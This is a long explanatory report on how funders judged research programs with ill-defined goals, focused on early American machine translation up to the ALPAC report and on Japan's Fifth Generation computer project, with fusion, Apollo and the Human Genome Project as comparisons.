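# Lessons from well-funded research programs with ill-defined targets

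## What makes a research target ill-defined?

A research program has an ill-defined target when the people behind it have no agreed test of success, no agreed use for the result, or no known route to it. Governments have paid for several such programs, some of them for decades. *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966), a report by an advisory committee of the National Academy of Sciences, reports that United States agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation in ten years. Japan spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) on its Fifth Generation computer project between 1982 and 1992, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Governments have also funded research since about 1950 on fusion power, which would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei as the sun does. The declared aim of much current spending on artificial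 intelligence is general AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and people also disagree about what would count as that.

Funders decide whether to renew budgets every year or every few years, usually long before anyone can tell whether the goal was sensible. In the meantime, they have to judge the program by something else.

### Three ways for a goal to be vague

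John McCarthy (1983), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, the reissue of a 1956 paper, called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions that confirms a correct one in a finite number of steps. The test need not reject a wrong answer in finite time, so a machine that tries every candidate in turn will find a solution if one exists, but "will never know enough to give up" if none does. McCarthy also noted that blind search doesn't make use of partial success, although knowing when one is close is a great help in any search. He granted that some worthwhile problems don't meet the definition, because their answers are more or less satisfactory and there is no way to decide in reasonable time whether a better one exists.

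A research program is not a Turing machine (the mathematical model of a computer that the paper deals with), but funders run into the same troubles. A perfect test for success is no test for hopelessness, and it gives no reading at all until the end. Funders also want more than a solution. They want something that somebody can use, and they want to know roughly what work they are buying. So a research goal can be vague in three ways:

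1. *No agreed success test.* A success test is an observation, agreed in advance, that would show that the program has met its goal.
2. *No agreed use.* People may know what the finished thing should do and still disagree about who needs it, or what it would replace.
3. *No known route.* Nobody can list the steps, because some of them wait on discoveries that nobody has made.

Researchers normally don't know in advance how to reach their target, and on its own this is probably the least harmful of these problems. If there is a clear test for success, everyone can at least tell that they have not yet succeeded.

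Apollo is the standard example of a goal with a clear test. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the end of the decade. NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* dates the achievement to July 20, 1969, when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface, though the goal also required a safe return, which came four days later. The purpose was also clear, though not scientific. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union at something in space, and he picked a landing partly because the United States had a good chance of doing it first.

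The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the sequence of human DNA, had numerical criteria for success. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* gives the aim as finishing 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the sequence to 99.99 percent accuracy. By April 2003 the project had finished 99 percent of that part to the same standard. It also had intermediate targets, such as reducing the cost of each finished base (one letter of the sequence) to below 25 cents, and by November 2002 laboratories had brought it under 9 cents. *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998) set a deadline of the end of 2003 for the full sequence, two years sooner than earlier projections.

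Even here, some of the clarity was a matter of convention. The planners spoke of the full sequence, but the numerical target covered only the part containing genes. One goal, to "develop genomic-scale technologies", had no numerical target, which made it easy to meet. The Department of Energy records it as achieved four times between 1994 and 2002, each time by a different technique.

The targets in this report's three main cases are ill-defined in different ways. Fusion has a clear physical test, since physicists can measure whether the fuel gives out more energy than they put into it. But it has no agreed commercial test, which would specify how cheap and steady the electricity must be and which competitors to compare it with.

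Machine translation had a stated goal but no agreed way to tell whether a translation met it. ALPAC described the practical goal as useful English text, ultimately "indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist", but found that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of any translation, human or machine. The question was still open five years later, when the US Air Force funded *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Lehmann and Stachowitz, 1971), whose participants and twenty consultants could not agree on what "high quality" meant. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had earlier proposed the work of an average human translator as the standard. The study concluded that there is no absolute standard, only standards for particular users with particular purposes. American scientists at Oak Ridge, for instance, readily understood Russian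 articles in crude machine English that no publisher of novels would have accepted. Translation quality therefore can't be judged until someone decides who will read the translation and for what purpose.

The Fifth Generation project was vaguer still. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) describes the machines the Japanese planners wanted, whose intelligence would "approach that of a human being" and whose uses would range from fishing and farming to the care of the aged. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* gives the technical goal as "research and development on new computer technology" oriented toward knowledge-based information processing. Because this goal describes an activity, the project could meet it by doing the research, whatever the results.

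Such a goal can seem close to the present state of the art or far from it, depending on how one reads its words. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books asked whether the Japanese plan was really so ambitious. The reviewer wrote that not much remained to do by the standards that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell seemed to hold twenty-five years earlier, but that the prospects of full success were very dim if "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings.

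Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson drew up a related list in 2008 by comparing vaccination with the teaching of reading. As Hill summarizes them in *three rules for technological fixes*, research is most likely to solve a social problem when the technology embodies the link between cause and effect, when people can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and when a standardized technical core already exists to improve on. Uncontroversial criteria amount to a success test. Requiring an existing core is stricter than requiring a known route, and it seems too strict as a general rule for funders because it would rule out the first technology of any kind. The first vaccine, for example, came from trial and error and folk wisdom, as Sarewitz and Nelson say in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Their rules are more useful for deciding where funding is fairly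 sure to produce results than for judging which distant goals people can reach.

### McCarthy's objection to an Apollo for AI

The phrase "ill-defined" comes up in a 1983 argument about whether the United States should answer the Japanese project with one of its own. In their book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge in a narrow field), and the science writer Pamela McCorduck predicted substantial success for Japan and warned that America would fall behind without a similarly coherent effort. McCarthy (1983), in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, thought they had treated two different projects as one.

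Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had two goals. One was to build parallel machines that run logic programs, which are written as statements from which the computer draws inferences. John McCarthy called this straightforward engineering and had little doubt that it would succeed. The other was to shift the main use of computers toward the intelligent processing of knowledge. McCarthy thought this goal defined neither the level of intelligence nor the applications clearly, and that abilities such as common sense would need "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT, the institute in charge of the project, he asked who was working on common sense, his own field, and was told that nobody was. He did not think the problem suited the staff, who were about forty young engineers on three-year loans from computer companies.

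He therefore opposed an Apollo-style program. Apollo, he argued, began with a fairly precise, complete plan that did not depend on new science, so managers could push the work in the plan and ruthlessly cut everything else. When nobody can predict which research will prove relevant, the same cuts eliminate the research the program needs. A central plan is also prone to capture by the group with the best political skills, and he pointed out that the integrated circuits of the day descended from an approach the government had declined to support in 1960. He wanted money for unsolicited proposals instead, with researchers choosing the goals and funders comparing each project with its competitors.

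McCarthy was not neutral, since that arrangement would have suited a laboratory like his. He also made Apollo sound slightly more settled than it was. In 1961, Kennedy asked for money to develop liquid-fuel and solid-fuel boosters side by side until engineers knew which was better. Money could settle that choice because both kinds of rocket were known. It could not settle how to give a machine common sense in the same way, because nobody had two candidate designs to build and compare.

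A more serious doubt is whether rigid planning was the problem. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the Japanese planned each of the three stages in detail only at the end of the previous one, and let the budget depend on achievements. The genome planners also revised their schedule along the way, but unlike the Japanese, they could define achievements in numbers. McCarthy's remedy, having funders compare proposals, does not provide such a measure either. It shows funders which researcher looks strongest, but tells them little about whether the field as a whole is getting closer to a goal.

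### What funders go by

Funders have relied on demonstrations, proxy measures, use tests and the opinion of expert panels in place of a success test. These all carry some information but can mislead. Suppose a ministry is paying for a machine that can "cook as well as a person".

A *demonstration* is a public showing of a system on material that its builders chose. For example, a machine may make a real omelette on television with the eggs placed exactly where its programmers wanted them, but viewers don't learn how it would manage in an unfamiliar kitchen. ALPAC made this point when it called early machine translations of simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

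A *proxy measure* is a quantity that people track because they think it rises as they get closer to their goal. Suppose a ministry funds a cooking machine and counts the recipes it can follow. The count could rise from fifty to five thousand, and be accurate, while the machine still stops whenever there is no salt. A proxy is only as good as the reason for linking it to the goal. Fusion researchers have a strong reason, because plasma physics relates the quantities they track to the energy the fuel will release. The Fifth Generation engineers could count how many logical inferences their machines made per second, but nobody had a theory relating that speed to good judgment. Tying funding to a proxy also creates a risk that the team will work to raise the proxy, as when the ministry's team spends its time adding recipes.

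A *use test* compares a system with the existing way of doing the job, by cost, speed and quality. In a works canteen, for example, the machine's lunches might cost three times as much as the cook's. This is the most sober of the four kinds of evidence, and it gives buyers the information they want, but it can mislead in either direction about research progress. The bad result in the canteen may reflect this year's price of robot arms. A good result might come from a machine that reheats frozen dinners, which is useful but isn't progress toward cooking.

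On an *expert panel*, the roboticists understand the machine but depend on its funding, while the canteen managers have no stake in it but no idea what ten more years of work could bring. Expertise may also settle little. Feigenbaum and McCarthy were both at Stanford and both knew Japan's Fifth Generation project at first hand, yet in the same year they expected quite different things of it. ALPAC's chairman reported "many strongly held but often conflicting opinions" about machine translation, though his own committee ended up unanimous.

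Whether a funder can apply a use test or a proxy measure depends partly on what the goal lacks. A use test requires an agreed use, and a proxy measure requires at least some theory of how to reach the goal. Demonstrations and panels require neither, which may be why they carry so much weight when the goal is vaguest.

### How programs end

Programs with ill-defined targets end in three ways: *cancellation*, when the funder withdraws support early; *expiry*, when the planned term runs out; and *redirection*, when the money continues but for a different goal. A redirected program often keeps the same people in the same buildings, so outsiders may not notice that the original program has ended.

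It is fair to judge a goal by how its program ended if the funder had a *stopping rule*, a condition fixed in advance for ending support, and the program met it. Without one, a cancellation may only mean that someone lost patience or wanted the money elsewhere. An outsider can learn even less when a program ends because its term ran out. When the Fifth Generation project reached the end of its term, ICOT announced that it had established the basic technologies for large-scale parallel knowledge processing. A skeptic could reply that no machine had come near human intelligence, and the two claims would not contradict each other.

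In practice, a program's ending can also combine cancellation and redirection. Soon after ALPAC's report came out, Nelson (1967) found in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions were still working on machine translation, which looks like cancellation. But the committee had also proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on research on language with computers, which would have been a redirection.

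| Case | Dates | Main funders | Stated goal | Kind of vagueness | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early machine translation (United States) | Mid-1950s to 1966 | Department of Defense, National Science Foundation, CIA | Accurate, readable English from foreign technical text | No agreed test of quality; disputed use; no known route | Mostly cancellation |
| Fifth Generation project (Japan) | 1982 to 1992 | Ministry of International Trade and Industry | New computers for processing knowledge | No test for the intelligence sought; no agreed use; no known route to common sense | Expiry |
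| Fusion power | About 1950 to the present | National governments, later also private investors | Practical electricity from fusion | Clear physical test, but no agreed commercial one | Still running |

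## How did funders judge early machine translation, and why did they stop?

American agencies began funding machine translation on a large scale after a demonstration in 1954. Most of that funding ended after a committee published a test of how useful the translations were in 1966, though some agencies had pulled out earlier. Between 1954 and 1966, the agencies had no rule for deciding when to stop.

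Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that in June 1952 machine translation research worldwide amounted to about three full-time researchers and little more than ten thousand dollars a year. By 1958 the United States alone was spending about $1.5 million a year, and some 150 Americans worked on the problem full or part time.

The motive was mostly practical. Before the demonstration, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that a strong incentive for the research was the "severe shortage" of people who could translate scientific material accurately or quickly scan what an enemy printed. He also thought fully automatic, accurate translation was out of the question in the near future.

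### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Leon Dostert had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials and later ran the languages institute at Georgetown University. He went to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a skeptic, but left persuaded that a small working experiment would do more good than further theory. IBM provided a 701 computer and a programmer, and the linguist Paul Garvin analyzed the Russian.

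On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed English translations. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs the program, which had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. IBM reported more than sixty sentences. Most were about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", and about a dozen were on general subjects.

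The rules covered keeping two words in order, swapping them, choosing between two English equivalents based on the next or previous word, leaving a word out, and adding one. Number codes in the dictionary triggered the rules. For example, the Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its code, 141, made the program check the previous word for code 241 or 242. *Nauka* ("science") carried 242, which selected the second meaning, so the machine printed "science of".

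Garvin could assign the codes to suit the sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things, and the program chose between them by the code on the preceding word. The name Vladimir had the code for "appears", because in the demonstration Vladimir appears for work late in the morning. The word for "law" had the code for "constitutes". Russians use the same verb to say that someone is the director, so the program would presumably have mistranslated a sentence saying that Vladimir is the director. The demonstration sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

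Hutchins doesn't call this a fraud. The program ran, and it could have handled other chemistry sentences of the same pattern once someone added the words. But the general sentences, which reporters preferred to print, relied on entries Garvin had designed for that one occasion.

Dostert told the press that the program was a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights, and that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he also forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

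The demonstration was very effective at raising money. The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of Dostert's, supplied about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. Dostert used the money to organize a group of more than twenty researchers, who studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. The research they were funded to do therefore had almost no technical connection to the program that had won the funding.

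### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

In late 1958 Bar-Hillel visited almost all the major American groups. He concluded that their early progress had misled them. They had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and an expert reader could make enough sense of the crude output to think a finished system was close.

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued his case with the sentence "The box was in the pen." In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and has just found it. Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure at once. He claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer do the same, except by an arbitrary trick that would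 fail on the next example.

The usual answer at the time was to look at more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had argued that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for an intelligent reader. No word near "pen" settles its meaning, so the reader has to rely on knowing roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

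Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't give the machine that knowledge too. He said that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an endless number of facts, he argued. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones at the right moment.

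This is a good argument that no known program could translate as well as a person, but a much weaker one that no imaginable program could. The example of the chairs even counts against Bar-Hillel a little. If people can derive endless facts from a few, then a machine needs only a large stock of facts and some way of drawing on them, not an endless encyclopedia. Later programs did get past the problem Bar-Hillel found. But for an agency deciding on next year's budget, it was probably enough that no known program could solve it.

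He also explained why progress looked faster than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that cuts these to about eighty seems nearly finished, but it may have settled only sixteen words and left four with three possible meanings each (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). Those four may take many times the effort of the other sixteen, so the number of renderings eliminated is a poor measure of progress. Bar-Hillel called relying on it the "80% fallacy", a phrase he borrowed from earlier researchers.

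He wanted the agencies to stick with computers but choose between quality and full automation. They could do without human help where rough output was good enough, and should otherwise pair the machine with a posteditor, a person who corrects its text. He thought this partnership had a serious chance of becoming commercial, but that researchers had led their sponsors to wait for the perfect system instead. He particularly disliked programs that picked the most likely meaning to produce smooth English, because readers might not notice when the choice was wrong.

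Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself in "a small but apparently growing minority" who doubted that fully automatic translation would ever match qualified translators. Anthony Oettinger, who had led translation research at Harvard, largely agreed. Oettinger (1963) blamed the idea's popularity on "overzealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain and on the wishful thinking of potential users.

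### Two grounds for funding

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee, on behalf of his own agency, the Department of Defense and the CIA. The committee, ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who later made a similar attack on speech recognition. Its members included Oettinger and David Hays of the RAND Corporation, both former translation researchers. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes both as disillusioned by then. They knew the work and no longer depended on its funding, which is unusual on an expert panel, but they had also largely made up their minds.

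ALPAC named two possible grounds for supporting research on language with computers. An agency could fund an intellectually challenging field that was broadly relevant to its mission, or it could fund work that clearly promised to cut costs soon, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. The committee decided that most of the money for machine translation had been given on the second, practical ground, and it judged the research on that basis.

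A project that produced terrible translations might still deserve its grant on scientific grounds if it taught people something about language. On practical grounds, it needed customers, a competitive price and acceptable quality. Judging projects on practical grounds was fair, given what the agencies had said they wanted, but it meant that a program with no known route to its goal had to show results soon.

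### The missing shortage

The committee examined the practical need for more translation and found that the supply of translators was well above demand. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation agency, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The public employment office in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time translator.

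An earlier congressional survey had seemed to show the opposite, because 45 information offices complained of a lack of translators. ALPAC wrote to them again and got 25 replies. Nine clearly confirmed the complaint, but seven of these said they lacked authorized posts, and only one said it lacked qualified people. The committee noted that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. It was puzzled that anyone would spend substantial sums to mechanize a "small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers.

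This disposed of the shortage that Bar-Hillel had cited in 1953, at least for American agencies reading Russian. Hutchins objects that the committee considered only those agencies' needs, and not other languages or what companies would need as trade became more international. The committee could reply that three American agencies had asked for its advice and that it had advised them. But readers applied its verdict to machine translation in general, and the committee had no evidence for a verdict that broad.

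ALPAC's way of measuring need had another problem. Users of one government program wanted five times as many free translations as it could supply. ALPAC dismissed this, arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That argument is reasonable when deciding whether to hire more translators at 1965 prices, but less so when asking what people would do with nearly free translation, which machines were partly meant to provide.

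### How good was the output?

ALPAC defined machine translation as turning machine-readable text into useful text in another language without human translation or editing. It said nobody had yet done this for general scientific text. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown group tried to produce something useful but had to have people edit the output, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

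The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system printed alternative translations, so a list of seeds included "onion/bow". Another translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Below these samples, the committee printed eleven sentences from the older Georgetown-IBM program, such as "The price of crude oil is determined by the market", and remarked that they were more readable.

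Hutchins calls the comparison a major flaw because the four general systems, two of them still experimental, translated an article that nobody had prepared them for, while the 1954 program translated only sentences that its builders had planned for. He is right that the samples don't show ten years of decline, but ALPAC warned that the 1954 text was simple or selected, and the committee had better evidence than this comparison.

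John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, ran an experiment to measure translation quality. He took four passages from a Russian book called *Machine and Thought* and picked 36 sentences at random from each, 144 in all. He had six English translations of each sentence, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen raters were Harvard undergraduates with a good background in science who knew no Russian. Another eighteen raters could read scientific Russian. Each rater judged all 144 sentences but saw only one translation of each.

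The raters first marked each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. A 9 meant that it read like ordinary text, and a 5 meant that the reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Carroll measured accuracy indirectly. After reading the translation, a rater read the original, or a careful English version of it if he knew no Russian, and marked how much it added to what he had understood, as a measure of how much the translation had lost.

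| Translation | Mean intelligibility (raters without Russian) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, quickly dictated | 8.21 |
| Human, another quick version | 7.36 |
| Machine, best | 5.72 |
| Machine, middle | 5.50 |
| Machine, worst | 4.73 |

The worst human translation and the best machine translation differed by 1.64 points, more than the human translations differed from one another. Ranking the translations by accuracy or by reading time, which the raters measured with stopwatches, gave almost the same order. A few machine-translated sentences scored higher than a few human-translated ones. The difference between the two best human translations was negligible, so the care that went into the published one had made little difference.

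The raters read the sentences in random order, without the surrounding text. That may have lowered the ratings of the machine versions more, since readers can often work out a garbled sentence from the ones around it. The raters were also undergraduates, not specialists reading in their own field. Still, the method probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

Carroll's scale was also the closest the field had come to a test of success. There had been other experiments since 1958, but he found their methods too laborious, arbitrary or unreliable for general use. He pointed out that researchers could use his scale to track how close machines were getting to human translators. The agencies might have used something like it to follow progress from the start, but it appeared in the same report that removed the practical case for more funding.

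### What a bad translation costs its readers

Poor output could still be worth having if it was cheap enough. ALPAC worked out when it would be, for unedited machine translation from Russian:

S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

S is the saving, in dollars per 1,000 Russian words, from using the machine instead of a person. The other terms, with the committee's figures, are:

- CH, the cost of human translation: $21.60 per 1,000 words, the price at the Joint Publications Research Service
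- CM, the cost of machine translation: $7.63 per 1,000 words
- W, the cost of a reader's time: $10 an hour
- N, the number of people who read the translation
- TH, the time to read 1,000 words of human translation: 0.08 hours
- TM, the time to read 1,000 words of machine translation: 0.16 hours

The reading times assume that raw machine output takes twice as long to read, as Carroll had found. With these figures the equation becomes

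S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N

The machine saves $13.97 once, when it makes the translation. After that, every reader loses 80 cents' worth of working time. Seventeen readers lose $13.60 between them, which leaves a saving of 37 cents. Eighteen lose $14.40, and the agency is 43 cents worse off than if it had paid a translator. At one agency, about 90 percent of translated documents went out in 175 copies. If each copy had one reader, the loss would be about $126 per 1,000 words. (ALPAC printed $127.03, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

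The equation also shows that cheaper computers would not have helped much. If the machine translation had cost nothing, the saving would have been 21.60 − 0.80N, which falls to zero at 27 readers. For a widely read document, the saving depended almost entirely on how hard the English was to read.

That makes the reading times the weak point. ALPAC also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research in which people read raw machine output only 21 percent more slowly than human translation, rather than at half the speed. With that figure, the break-even point rises from about 17 readers to between 65 and 83, depending on whether the 21 percent refers to speed or to time. But the same readers' comprehension scores were 29 percent lower with machine output in physics and 25 percent lower in the earth sciences, and the equation has no term for misunderstanding. It is also doubtful that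 all 175 copies were read.

ALPAC's equation also has no term for the time readers spend waiting, which mattered at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where the Georgetown system was in use. After ALPAC's report came out, François Kertesz of the laboratory's technical information division said that 16 to 20 scientists there had used unedited translations regularly for two years. They were satisfied, though none of them thought the grammar was good. The service was no cheaper than human translation, but it was much faster. With so few users, hardly any article can have had 18 readers, so machine translation might have come out ahead here even by ALPAC's equation. However, the evidence came from only about twenty people, who had chosen to use the service.

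Postediting, which Bar-Hillel had favored, was the remaining option. The Air Force ran a postediting service at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, with 43 staff and an output of about 100,000 words a day. ALPAC put the service's cost at $36 per 1,000 Russian words, before overhead. That was slightly less than the division paid for its own human translators, but more than the $33 it paid outside contractors and far more than the $21.60 the Joint Publications Research Service charged. The service was also slow, taking 109 days for an average document, mostly because of delays in postediting and production.

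The committee also had 23 translators both postedit machine output and translate from scratch. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at each task. The four fastest translators lost about a third of their output when postediting, while the four slowest gained about as much. Eight people found postediting harder than translation, eight found it easier, and most of the others saw little difference. Hutchins complains that the committee put these mixed results in an appendix but gave prominence in its main text to one translator who had found the work miserable. The complaint about emphasis is fair, but the technology was supposed to save translators' time, and on average it saved none.

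### What stopped, and what the committee wanted to keep

R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, rejected the report when it appeared in November 1966. He said the committee had not discussed the subject with his group and should have looked harder at places that already used machine translation. He predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years, almost the same interval Dostert had given in 1954. Macdonald admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people on the field, and by then a sponsor had little reason to trust another forecast of this kind. In 1971 an Air Force reviewer, introducing the study by Lehmann and Stachowitz, also expected quality translations "in the near future".

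Some sponsors had cut their funding well before the report. ALPAC's accounts show Air Force spending falling from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It rose to about $2 million in 1964, the year the Ohio service became fully operational, then fell to $680,000 in 1965. The CIA's listed support for Georgetown ran only to March 1963. According to Hutchins, the projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, increased its support, with grants on ALPAC's list adding up to about $650,000 for 1961 and about $1.5 million for 1964. The report gave the agencies that were already leaving a reason they could cite, and it made it hard for others to keep funding the work. Hutchins credits it with ending substantial American funding for some twenty years, although a few projects continued into the 1970s.

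Hutchins also disputes the committee's figure of $20 million for the agencies' spending. The total includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself and about $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that few people counted as machine translation even then. It also includes large military sums with no named recipients, much of which may have gone on computer equipment. He thinks the true figure for American translation research was nearer $12 million or $13 million. ALPAC had warned that other estimates were possible. The correction matters when comparing the cost of research programs, but it wouldn't have changed the committee's advice, which depended on what the agencies could expect to get next.

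The committee also recommended work in two areas. One was practical work to make translation faster, cheaper and easier to evaluate, including computer-made glossaries for human translators. The other, which it put first, was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The committee wrote that linguistics "should be supported as science" and that funders should not judge it by any foreseeable contribution to practical translation. This recommendation explicitly included experiments in translation, with or without machines. The committee reasoned that the failed translation work had already taught linguists a good deal. For instance, when researchers used computers to parse ordinary sentences, they found grammatical ambiguities that most linguists had not believed were there.

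The committee wanted some of the research to be funded for its scientific value rather than its practical use. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy panel that reviewed the report, passed on a fear that people who read it in isolation might end support for computational linguistics as well. Pierce therefore wrote a separate statement asking for money for the field, and the Academy printed it at the front of the report. Even so, the recommendation was easy to miss. When Hutchins summarized the report thirty years later, he listed nine items on practical translation as its final recommendations and left out the one on linguistics.

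## What did the Fifth Generation project promise, and how was it judged?

In 1981, fifteen years after ALPAC's report, Japanese planners listed machine translation among the things computers should do in the 1990s. JIPDEC, the information-processing center that published their plan, noted that work on translation had declined because the problem turned out to be too difficult. But the planners thought they knew why translation and the rest of artificial intelligence had stalled. Researchers tended to lose interest once they had solved a problem in principle, preparing the data took a lot of labor, and, worst of all, computers were too slow at anything except arithmetic.

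The Fifth Generation project followed from this diagnosis. If slow machines were the main obstacle, Japan could build fast ones designed for reasoning and give them to AI researchers early.

### Goals with and without numbers

JIPDEC set up the planning committee in 1979 at the request of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Its members came from universities, government laboratories, computer companies and a bank. Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of research at ICOT, the institute that ran the project, recalled well over a hundred meetings and about as many participants. David Kahaner, an American mathematician posted to Tokyo, reprinted Furukawa's account in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

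The committee started from Japan's problems. The country produced only about 15 percent of its energy, and the planners expected 12 percent of its people to be 65 or older by 1990. Factories had become efficient, but farms, fisheries, offices and public services had not. The planners wanted computers to help with these problems by simulating new sources of energy, running health services and letting people work from home. They also saw signs that computers might make Japan self-sufficient in food. The machines would hold conversations in everyday language, learn, write their own programs and "judge and process matters of common sense" without instructions.

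None of these goals came with a number. For some narrower tasks, however, JIPDEC did give figures:

| Task | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | None given | 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second |
| Translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words in several languages, 90 percent accuracy, at most 30 percent of the human cost |
| Answering questions in specialist fields | 2,000 words, 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
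| Typing from speech | Several hundred to several thousand words | About 10,000 words |
| Recognizing speakers | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
| Storing and finding pictures | About 10,000 pictures | About 100,000, each found in a tenth of a second on average |
| Playing Go | Casual amateur (10 kyu) | Strong amateur (1 dan) |

Of the project's targets, the Go program was the least useful but had the best test of success. Anyone could have checked it by entering the program against graded amateurs.

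The translation target called for 90 percent accuracy, but the planners did not say whether that meant words or sentences. If they meant words, a twenty-word sentence would contain two mistakes on average. If they meant sentences, only one in ten would need correction, but a translator would have to read all ten to find it. ALPAC's translators had saved no time on average by correcting machine output. The limit on cost was therefore the more useful half of the target, because it tested whether the system was useful in practice. A system whose errors were hard to find or correct would have failed that test, whatever its accuracy score.

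Most of the other figures measured size. A question-answering system with 10,000 rules can still give wrong answers, and a speech typewriter with a 10,000-word vocabulary may transcribe half of those words incorrectly. The planners set no error rate for either.

The planners were frank about how little they knew, and wrote that setting the right target would be one of the project's most important research topics. They wanted interim targets every three or four years to judge the work by, allowed for changes to the final target, and thought that finding a dead end early was as valuable as a success. This was sensible advice for research with no known route to its goal. But the planners named no result that would lead MITI to stop funding the project, and whoever ran it could replace a target that proved too hard.

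### What one logical inference is

The project's main measure of speed was LIPS, or logical inferences per second. JIPDEC defined one inference as one syllogism, which is a conclusion drawn from two statements. In Prolog, a language for logic programming, the two statements might look like this:

```
cat(tama).
animal(X) :- cat(X).
```

The first line is the fact that Tama is a cat, and the second is the rule that every cat is an animal. Suppose a user asks whether Tama is an animal. The machine finds the rule that could give this conclusion, puts Tama in place of X, and checks whether Tama is a cat. The first line confirms this, so the answer is yes. A machine that takes one such step each second runs at 1 LIPS.

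A Prolog programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine searches for a way to derive the answer from them, whereas most programming languages require the programmer to specify what the computer should do and in what order. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed ICOT's research center, pointed out that Prolog came out of research on machine translation. Fuchi (1987) showed in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* that a grammar rule such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase" turns almost directly into a line of Prolog.

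JIPDEC estimated that computers of the day reached 10,000 to 100,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS), because each inference took them 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions. The final target therefore called for machines at least a thousand times faster. The planners wanted many processors working at once. They did not expect faster circuits to be enough, since no signal can travel faster than light.

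Logic programs seemed to suit parallel machines. If two more rules stated that dogs and birds are also animals, one processor could try the cat rule while others tried the dog and bird rules to find out whether Tama is an animal. If a rule had several conditions, different processors could check them at the same time. In an ordinary program, each step often has to wait for the one before. Furukawa described logic programming as the agreed meeting point of hardware and software. One group could build parallel machines to run it, and another could use it to write intelligent programs.

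The project bet that parallel machines would run logic programs fast, and that enough fast inference would give something like understanding. The engineers could test the first bet by building the machines. Bar-Hillel's objection to translating machines also applies here, although a faster machine can draw more inferences from irrelevant facts without becoming too slow.

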